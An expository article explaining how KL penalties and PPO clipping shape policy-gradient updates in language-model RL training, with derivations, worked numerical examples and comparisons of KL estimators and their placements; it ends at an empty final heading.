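# How KL penalties and PPO clipping shape policy-gradient updates in language-model training

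## The two devices and the policies they compare

In the reinforcement learning stage of language-model training, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a grade called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one (a verifiable reward). Developers run this stage after pretraining on large amounts of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses.

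The optimiser can push the model too far in two ways. Over a whole training run, the model can drift so far from its starting point that it exploits errors in the reward model or stops writing sensible text. Lambert's *Regularization* lists repeated text, switches of language and readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers among the symptoms. A KL penalty addresses this drift by penalising the model for departing from a fixed reference model. Over a much shorter span, the model can move so far from the version that wrote the current batch of responses that the batch is no longer a good guide to which changes help. Clipping, the central rule of the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, addresses this problem by stopping a token's update once the token's probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was written.

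### Policies, gradients and advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms: the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $y_t$ is the next token, and an episode is a complete response. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, viewed as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ over next tokens, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

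Policy-gradient methods sample responses and then move the parameters in the direction

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ means an average over the sampled tokens. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely in its context. The number $A_t$, the advantage, scales that direction and gives it a sign. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, a positive multiplier makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the sampled token gains, the other tokens lose.

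The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard definition, which is the expected total reward after taking the action minus the expected total reward from the same state before choosing. Suppose half of all continuations from a partial solution reach the right answer, and 70% do after a particular next token. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, that token's advantage is 0.2.

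Nobody knows these expectations exactly, so training code estimates them. PPO traditionally trains a value model, a network that predicts the reward still to come from each partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that didn't affect the outcome.

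### Why a batch serves for several updates

The policy gradient above is valid for responses that the current parameters would produce. Each update changes the parameters, so strictly speaking the next one requires new responses. Generating them is slow, so practical systems reuse each batch for several updates. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by dividing each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and making one update on each. The eighth update therefore used responses generated before the previous seven updates.

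Reusing data in this way without any correction goes badly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient objective often lead to "destructively large policy updates". Part of the remedy is to reweight each token by the rollout ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{roll}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

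where $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ is the rollout policy, the version of the model that generated the batch. Say the rollout policy gave a token probability 0.10 and the current policy gives it 0.12. Fresh responses would contain that token, in that context, 1.2 times as often as the batch does, so the optimiser multiplies its advantage by 1.2. Averaging $\rho_t A_t$ over tokens from the rollout policy gives the same result as averaging $A_t$ over the current policy's own choices in the same contexts. The quantity $\rho_t A_t$ is known as the surrogate objective, because the optimiser maximises it in place of the true expected reward. At $\rho_t = 1$ its gradient is exactly the policy gradient.

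The ratio corrects for the choice of next token but not for the contexts, which are still the partial responses that the rollout policy wrote. If the current policy has come to prefer different openings, the batch contains little information about what should follow them. The surrogate is therefore reliable only near the rollout policy, within what researchers call a trust region.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on the error for language models. The true improvement in expected reward is at least the improvement that the surrogate predicts, minus

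$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

Here $T$ is the maximum response length, $\xi$ the largest possible absolute reward, and $D$ the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any partial response (half the sum of the absolute differences in token probabilities). This worst-case bound is severe. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, a distance of 0.001 allows an error of about 2, twice the range of the reward. The same paper proves a bound based on average divergence, which is tighter for long responses. The theory explains why staying close matters, but the worst-case bound is far too strict to serve as a practical limit, so clipping is used instead as a heuristic that takes little compute.

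### Three policies on three clocks

A run with both devices therefore involves three probability distributions over the same vocabulary.

| Policy | Symbol | What it is for | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | $\pi_\theta$ | The model under training | At every gradient update |
| Rollout policy | $\pi_{\text{roll}}$ | Source of the batch; denominator of the rollout ratio | With each new batch |
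| Reference model | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Fixed point for the KL penalty | Never, or at long intervals |

Papers often call the rollout policy the old policy or the behaviour policy. The name "old" is slightly misleading, since the reference model is usually much older.

The pseudocode in *DeepSeekMath* shows when each policy is updated, using three nested loops. The outermost copies the current policy into the reference model, the middle one copies it into the rollout policy and samples new responses, and the innermost updates the current policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training a reasoning model, gives figures for such a scheme. Each round of generation produced 8,192 responses, which the developers split into 16 minibatches for 16 updates. Every 400 updates, they replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The rollout policy was therefore never more than 15 updates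 behind when the optimiser computed a ratio, while the reference model could be hundreds behind. InstructGPT's reference model stayed fixed for the entire run of about 256,000 responses, or some 4,000 updates at the batch sizes given above.

If training makes only one update per batch, the current policy and the rollout policy are identical when that update is computed, so every rollout ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. The reinforcement learning run in *DeepSeekMath* was fully on-policy in this way, even though the GRPO objective contains a clipping term. In practice the ratios can still differ from 1, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Qi and colleagues show that the two can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters. None of this affects the reference model, so a KL penalty can be large in a run where clipping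 never acts.

### Measuring the distance to the reference model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the current policy and the reference model in one context, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, the reference model might give each token probability 0.5, while the current policy, after some training, gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio of current to reference probability is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ for A and $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$ for B. Weighting these by the current policy's probabilities gives a divergence of $0.9 \times 0.588 - 0.1 \times 1.609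 = 0.368$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and training code usually avoids the full sum. It looks only at the token that the model actually sampled and records the reference log-ratio,

$$\ell_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

In the example, this single number is 0.588 nine times in ten and −1.609 otherwise. It averages to the divergence if the samples come from the current policy, but a single value can be far from it and can even be negative, although the divergence never is. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so adding the tokens' log-ratios gives the log-ratio of the whole response.

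The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. The difference is larger when the reference model gives a token very low probability. If it gives A 0.99 and B 0.01, and the current policy moves to an even split, the divergence from current to reference is 1.61, against 0.64 in the other direction. The usual penalty puts the current policy first, and as Lambert notes, this makes it especially large when the current policy puts substantial probability where the reference model put little. The penalty is smaller for moving away from a token to which the reference model gave high probability.

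### The objective with both devices

GRPO's objective contains both devices side by side. For each prompt the rollout policy writes a group of responses. Token $t$ in response $i$ has rollout ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and advantage $A_{i,t}$, and it contributes

$$J_{i,t}(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{i,t}\big) - \beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}.$$

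The optimiser maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group and finally over prompts.

The clip function returns the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer end of that range otherwise. With the common choice $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The surrogate term is the smaller of the two products. For a token with advantage +1 and ratio 1.3, the products are 1.3 and 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. That value stays the same if the token's probability rises further, so the term contributes no gradient to raise it. If the ratio had fallen to 0.7, the minimum would be the unclipped 0.7, and the optimiser could still raise the token's probability.

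The last term is the KL penalty. $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}$ estimates the current policy's divergence from the reference model using the sampled token, and $\beta$ sets how much that divergence counts against reward. *DeepSeekMath* uses a somewhat more complex estimator than the plain log-ratio so that the estimate is never negative. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes only the penalty, and making $\varepsilon$ very large removes only the clipping. The two settings can be chosen independently, but their effects on a given token may depend on each other.

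In this arrangement, called KL in the loss, the penalty is a separate term that the optimiser differentiates directly. The older arrangement, KL in the reward, subtracts the penalty before computing any advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual version, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the response and the KL penalty is applied at each token. For a four-token response with a score of 1, $\beta = 0.05$, and reference log-ratios of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.4, the token rewards are −0.01, 0, +0.005 and 0.98. The third token earns a small bonus because the current policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The value model and advantage calculation then use these numbers like any other reward. $\beta$ no longer appears in the objective above but acts through $A_{i,t}$, so the KL penalty is subject to clipping like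 the rest of the advantage.

### Where the two devices came from

Clipping came out of work on simulated robots and Atari games. In trust region policy optimization (TRPO), Schulman and colleagues (2015) maximised the surrogate subject to a hard limit on the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. Their theory was based on a penalty, but the coefficient they derived from it would have made the steps very small. The hard limit allowed larger steps but required a more complicated optimisation that uses second-order information.

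PPO followed in 2017 as a simpler replacement that works with ordinary gradient ascent. Schulman and colleagues proposed the clipped objective and a KL penalty with an adjustable coefficient $\beta$, which could be used instead of clipping or alongside it. After each policy update, they measured the KL divergence, halved $\beta$ if the divergence was below two-thirds of a target value, and doubled $\beta$ if it was above one and a half times the target. The clipped version scored better in their robotics tests and became the standard.

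The penalty against a fixed model has another origin in KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while being penalised for deviating from some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to generative models of sequences in *Sequence Tutor*, published at a conference the following year. They pretrained a recurrent network on melodies or on text encodings of molecules, kept a frozen copy, and trained another copy for rewards such as the rules of music theory while penalising its divergence from the frozen one. They used variants of Q-learning, a different family of algorithms from policy gradients, so there was no clipping. One of the methods they adapted had originally used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, which limited the step size. They used the pretrained network as the prior instead, to retain what it had learned from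 data.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined the two lines of work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward equal to a reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the pretrained model. The penalty was intended to encourage varied output and keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. For tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, it was also part of the task itself, because the human raters judged style and the penalty was used to keep the text coherent and on topic. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the same combination to GPT-3, with a clip range of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.02$. The penalty's stated purpose there was to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model.

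In 2024, GRPO dropped the value model and moved the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, which kept the advantage calculation simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory because the system has to hold the current policy and the reference model but no value model. The system also doesn't need a separate copy of the rollout policy, since the recorded probabilities of the sampled tokens are enough to compute the ratios.

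### Names that invite confusion

"PPO's KL penalty" can mean two things. The penalty in the 2017 paper was an alternative to clipping, meant to serve the same purpose. It measures the divergence between the current policy and the rollout policy, so its reference point changes with every batch. The penalty in InstructGPT and its successors is used together with clipping and measures the divergence between the current policy and a frozen model. The two penalties also take the divergence in opposite directions, with the rollout policy first in the 2017 version. Recent papers still use the older sense. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), for example, introduces PPO through an objective with a KL penalty towards the policy that generated the data. The 2017 result that clipping beat a KL penalty therefore compares two ways of limiting the size of a step, and doesn't directly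 address whether a language model needs a reference model. The notation doesn't distinguish the two penalties, since the coefficient is called $\beta$ in both literatures. Both penalties have also been used with a self-adjusting coefficient. Ziegler and colleagues, like the 2017 paper, adjusted $\beta$ to reach a target divergence, but they measured that divergence from the pretrained model and changed $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time.

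"Clipped surrogate" refers to a clipped objective. The clip function acts on the rollout ratio and leaves the reward unchanged, limiting how far a single batch's rewards can move a token's probability. Clipping the reward would instead cap the score itself, so that a response graded 9 counts as, say, a 5, which would change which responses look good.

Gradient-norm clipping is a separate technique that most large training runs use, with or without reinforcement learning. The optimiser adds up the gradients from all the tokens in a minibatch and shrinks the resulting vector if its length exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size but keeps its direction, because every token's contribution shrinks by the same factor. PPO clipping acts before the gradients are summed. It removes the surrogate contributions of particular tokens and keeps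 the rest at full strength, so it can change the direction of the update as well as its length.

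## Theory of the KL penalty: a correction added to the advantage

The gradient of the KL penalty has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, so the penalty acts as a correction to the advantage of each response. The size of the correction depends on how far the current policy has drifted from the reference model. Deriving this result also shows which policy training would settle on, and why some common implementations of the penalty lead to a different one.

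### Deriving the gradient

Take a single prompt, and for now treat the whole response $y$ as one action. With $r(y)$ for the reward and $\ell(y)$ for the reference log-ratio of the response, the penalised objective is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\big[r(y) - \beta\,\ell(y)\big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The parameters appear twice in each term, once in the probability that weights the response and once inside $\ell(y)$. The product rule gives one sum for each appearance:

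$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y)\,\big[r(y) - \beta\,\ell(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The reference model is frozen, so only the current policy contributes to the gradient of $\ell(y)$. The second sum is zero. Because $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\pi_\theta$, it equals the gradient of the total probability of all responses, and that total is always 1. The same identity turns the first sum into an average over sampled responses:

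$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y) - \beta\,\ell(y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big].$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt, doesn't change the expected gradient, for the same reason that the second sum vanished. The reward then becomes the advantage, and the multiplier of each response is $A(y) - \beta\,\ell(y)$. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives a similar proof, and much of the paper follows from this formula.

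### A graded correction that can change an update's sign

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct, so that a correct one has an advantage of +0.5, and let $\beta$ be 0.05. While the policy still matches the reference model, the log-ratio $\ell$ is 0 and the correct response has a multiplier of 0.5. The multiplier falls to 0.25 at a log-ratio of 5 and to zero at 10. At 15 it is −0.25, so the optimiser makes the correct response less likely. A wrong response, with an advantage of −0.5, has a multiplier of +0.25 at a log-ratio of −15, so the optimiser makes it more likely when it has become far less likely than under the reference model.

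The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small changes at each token can add up to a large correction in a long response. For example, a 500-token response has a log-ratio of 10 if each token is about 2% more likely than under the reference model.

The log-ratio at which the update reverses depends on the baseline. The log-ratio averages to the KL divergence, which is positive, so after some training most sampled responses carry a penalty. Training code can subtract that average, leaving a multiplier of $A(y) - \beta\,(\ell(y) - \mathrm{KL})$. If the divergence in the example has reached 8, the update for the correct response reverses at a log-ratio of 18 instead of 10. Subtracting the average changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe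 the true divergence as a near-optimal baseline and suggest approximating it by the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch.

The correction applies even when the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. For example, if all the sampled responses to a prompt are correct, their advantages are zero, but the penalty still moves probability back towards the reference model.

### The policy at the optimum

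A multiplier that is the same for every response acts like a baseline and has no effect on average. Training therefore comes to rest when $r(y) - \beta\,\ell(y)$ takes the same value for every response. Solving that condition for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Rewriting the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ and substituting it into the objective confirms that this is the maximum:

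$$J(\theta) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the parameters, and it is zero exactly when the policy equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof. The KL divergence in the last term is easy to confuse with the penalty, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Maximising the whole objective minimises the divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$.

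Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The success rate rises to 40% at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.98% at $\beta = 0.1$. The probabilities of all correct answers are scaled by the same factor, so if the reference model writes one of them three times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward.

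### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The prior is the reference model, a distribution over responses before any evidence about which ones are good. The evidence is an imaginary observation that the response is optimal, which has probability proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ given response $y$. The posterior is $\pi^*$. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the evidence is 7.4 times as likely under a correct answer as under a wrong one. Prior odds of 1 to 4 for a correct answer therefore become posterior odds of about 1.85 to 1, which is the 65% found above.

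Computing the posterior exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training searches for the closest distribution that the network can represent, a procedure called variational inference. Korbak and colleagues derive the KL-penalised objective from this inference problem instead of from reward maximisation. On their account, the penalty is part of the definition of the task, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a vanishing penalty as treating the observation as certain.

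Both descriptions use the same mathematics, so the Bayesian one adds no new predictions about training. It mainly helps in thinking about what a reward means. If a reward is the logarithm of a likelihood, adding 1 to it multiplies the likelihood by $e$, and $\beta$ should follow from how reliable the reward is. In practice, developers usually choose the reward's scale for convenience and tune $\beta$ by trial. The result also describes only the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which training won't reach if it stops early or if the network can't represent that policy.

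### Drift in later tokens

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Putting that sum into the gradient would multiply every token's update by the log-ratio of the entire response. Tang and Munos show that about half of the resulting terms can go. When the model chooses token $t$, the log-ratios of the earlier tokens are already fixed numbers, and a fixed multiplier has no effect on average. What remains is

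$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ell_t + \sum_{s>t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Each token's coefficient has one term for the token's own drift and another for the drift of all later tokens. The second term is needed because each token becomes part of the context in which the model generates the later ones.

KL in the reward includes both parts, because each token's advantage sums the penalties from that token onwards. KL in the loss includes only the first part, because the code differentiates each token's penalty separately and treats the contexts as fixed. For the previous section's four-token response, with log-ratios of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.4, the coefficients in the two placements without discounting or a baseline are as follows.

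| Token | Own drift only (KL in the loss) | Own and later drift (KL in the reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The third token is less likely than under the reference model, so a penalty on its own drift raises its probability. Once the coefficient includes the fourth token's drift, it becomes positive, which lowers the third token's probability. If this pattern held across many samples, the third token would be leading to contexts where the model departs from the reference model, and the model could reduce the divergence by avoiding that token. KL in the loss can only correct the departure at the fourth token.

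The fuller version is noisier, because sums over hundreds of later tokens vary a lot between samples, and most of that variation has nothing to do with the current token. PPO's value model removes some of this noise by predicting the penalties still to come, so that a token's advantage reflects only how much more drift followed than usual. Algorithms without a value model can subtract an average over other responses. When the penalty is in the loss instead, code can compute it exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position. This removes the noise from sampling the token but, as Tang and Munos note, still leaves out the effect on later contexts.

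### Three estimators of the same divergence

Three formulas for estimating the penalty from sampled tokens are in common use. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared them in a blog post. In terms of a token's reference log-ratio $\ell$, they are

$$K_1 = \ell, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell^2, \qquad K_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell,$$

where $e^{-\ell}$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy.

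K1 is the plain log-ratio $\ell$, which is unbiased (right on average) but noisy and often negative. K2 is never negative and varies less, but it is slightly biased. K3 adds $e^{-\ell} - 1$ to K1. This term averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the reference probabilities sum to 1, so K3 is also unbiased, and it is never negative.

The earlier two-token example, in which the current policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 and the true divergence is 0.368, shows the difference.

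| Estimator | Value when A is sampled | Value when B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| K2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| K3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

K3 estimates the KL divergence only if the tokens come from the distribution being scored, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. With tokens from any other source, it doesn't estimate the divergence in either direction. K3 can also become extremely noisy when the current policy rarely samples something to which the reference model assigns high probability. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with two bell curves, a narrow one for the policy and a wide one for the reference, whose true divergence was 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples, K1's average stayed between 1.126 and 1.135, while K3's average ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 and its standard deviation from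 1.5 to 26.7. K3's variance is infinite in that example, but for a language model with a finite vocabulary it is finite, though it can still be very large.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a more accurate, Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average. But how accurately an estimator measures the KL divergence is a poor guide to how it behaves as a penalty, because training uses the gradient rather than the value.

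### The same formula in two placements

Training code obtains gradients by automatic differentiation. It differentiates the formula it has been given at the sampled token, and it can't differentiate the act of sampling. The true gradient of an estimator's average needs both:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[K] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla K\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

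The first term comes from the change in the formula's value, and the second from the change in which tokens the policy samples. Putting the KL in the loss gives only the first term. Putting it in the reward gives only the second, because the code treats the reward as a constant and multiplies it by the gradient of the log-probability. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to compare K1 and K3 in both placements.

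In every case the result is a coefficient times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the table lists the coefficient for each of the six combinations. It gives values for a token at 10 times its reference probability ($\ell = 2.30$) and one at a tenth of it ($\ell = -2.30$). The values include only the token's own drift, before multiplication by $\beta$. Positive values lower the token's probability.

| Estimator and placement | Coefficient | At 10 times the reference probability | At one tenth |
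|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | $\ell$ | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| K1 in the loss | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| K2 in the reward | $\ell^2/2$ | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| K2 in the loss | $\ell$ | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| K3 in the reward | $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$ | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| K3 in the loss | $1 - e^{-\ell}$ | 0.90 | −9 |

The correct coefficient is $\ell$, as derived at the start of the section. Putting K1 in the reward gives this coefficient, so the older method used by Ziegler and colleagues and in InstructGPT was sound.

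**K1 in the loss** has a coefficient of 1 for every token. Differentiating $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ removes the reference model, so the update pushes down every sampled token with the same weight. These pushes cancel on average because the expected gradient is $\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which the derivation showed is zero. Although K1 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, putting it in the loss adds only noise to the gradient.

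**K2 in the loss** has the correct coefficient, even though K2 is the only one of the three estimators with the wrong average. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that K1 has the reverse problem, with the right value but the wrong gradient. K2 fails in the reward because its coefficient is positive whether a token's probability is above or below the reference, so it discourages even tokens whose probability is already too low.

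**K3 in the loss** is the version that GRPO uses. Its expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

so it minimises the divergence with the two distributions swapped. Most papers call this the forward KL and the intended one the reverse KL, although Tang and Munos use the names the other way round. The penalty does pull the policy towards the reference model, but Tang and Munos call the effect incidental. All of it comes from the added term $e^{-\ell} - 1$, whose purpose was to reduce noise. One could multiply that term by any number $\lambda$ and still have an unbiased estimate of the divergence, yet the strength of the penalty would be proportional to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ it would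 disappear.

**K3 in the reward** has a coefficient that is never negative and is largest for tokens that the policy makes much less likely than the reference does. A token at a tenth of its reference probability has a coefficient of 6.70, which pushes its probability down further. Shah and colleagues show that the expected gradient equals the correct gradient, that of the reverse KL, minus the gradient of the forward KL. Minimising this penalty therefore pushes the reverse KL down and the forward KL up.

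Code that puts K3 in both the loss and the reward has the right gradient, because the loss contributes $1 - e^{-\ell}$ and the reward contributes $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$, which sum to exactly $\ell$. Shah and colleagues make the same point for K1, where the loss contributes an extra 1 that averages to zero.

### A different penalty has a different optimum

Since K3 in the loss minimises another divergence, it also leads to another policy. Tang and Munos give the optimum for a reward combined with the forward KL:

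$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^* - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda^*$ (unrelated to the multiplier above) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential has gone. For the question that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, the two formulas compare as follows.

| $\beta$ | Success rate with the intended penalty | Success rate with the forward KL |
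|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% |

When the penalty is strong, the difference is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the forward KL leaves 8% of the probability on wrong answers, compared with 0.02% for the reverse KL, because it heavily penalises any policy that stops producing responses the reference model produces. This calculation treats the whole response as a single action. Real code applies K3 to each token, in contexts the current policy wrote, and Tang and Munos point out that the result isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

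They tested the theory on a problem small enough to solve exactly, with 100 possible actions, random rewards and four samples per update. When the only goal was to reduce the divergence from a reference, the correct gradient reduced it, K3 in the loss reduced it more slowly, and K1 in the loss let it grow as the parameters drifted at random. With a reward added, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to $\pi^*$ as the number of samples rose. With K3 in the loss, the distance to $\pi^*$ levelled off above zero, and the policy approached the forward-KL optimum instead. The test shows that the difference in optimum appears in actual optimization, but it can't show how often language-model training moves far enough from the reference model for the difference to matter.

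### When K2 in the loss equals K1 in the reward

Liu and colleagues prove that these two combinations have the same expected gradient and recommend either. Their proof assumes conditions that often don't hold in ordinary training.

The samples must come from the current policy. After the first update on a batch they no longer do.

The proof also treats the entire response as one action, so its K2 is half the square of the whole response's log-ratio. Most code computes K2 separately for each token and adds the results. That sum has the right gradient for each token's own drift but leaves out drift at later tokens, so it matches only part of K1 in the reward. In the four-token example, the two methods would push the third token's probability in opposite directions.

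Finally, the penalty must carry the same weight in the loss as in the reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales a penalty already subtracted from the reward but not one in the loss. The effective $\beta$ of the reward penalty therefore changes from prompt to prompt. The effect is most extreme when every response in a group is correct. With $\beta = 0.001$ and log-ratios of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the penalised rewards are 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996. Normalisation turns them into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and any other positive $\beta$ would give the same result. Liu and colleagues describe this amplification for nearly equal rewards in general and suggest setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

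### How strongly each version pulls

Close to the reference model, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss give a token nearly the same coefficient. At 1.1 times the reference probability, the coefficients are 0.095 for K1 and 0.091 for K3. The gap widens with drift, to 2.30 and 0.9 at 10 times the reference probability and 4.61 and 0.99 at 100 times. K3's coefficient in the loss can never exceed 1, so once a token is well above its reference probability, further increases barely change the coefficient. At a tenth of the reference probability, the coefficients are −2.30 for K1 and −9 for K3, and at a hundredth they are −4.61 and −99.

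The large negative coefficients have less effect on average than their size suggests, because the policy rarely samples the tokens that produce them. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.01 and the current policy gives it 0.001. Its coefficient under K3 in the loss is −9, but it comes up only once in a thousand samples, so its average pull is 0.009. Under K1 in the reward, the average pull is 0.0023. K3 therefore pulls about four times as hard on such a token, through rare, large updates. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the K3 coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, which grows very quickly when the policy abandons tokens that the reference model uses. For a token promoted to 10 times its reference probability, K1 pulls about 2.6 times as hard as K3.

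This asymmetry matters for reward-driven training, where the usual worry is that the optimiser has promoted a token or phrase too far. K3 in the loss is weakest in that case. Liu and colleagues also discuss an alternative, the loss used for the model MiniMax-01, whose coefficient is $\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{ref}}$. This coefficient stays between −1 and 1, so no single token can dominate an update. But it is small for rare tokens, such as −0.009 for the one above.

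### A test against exact gradients

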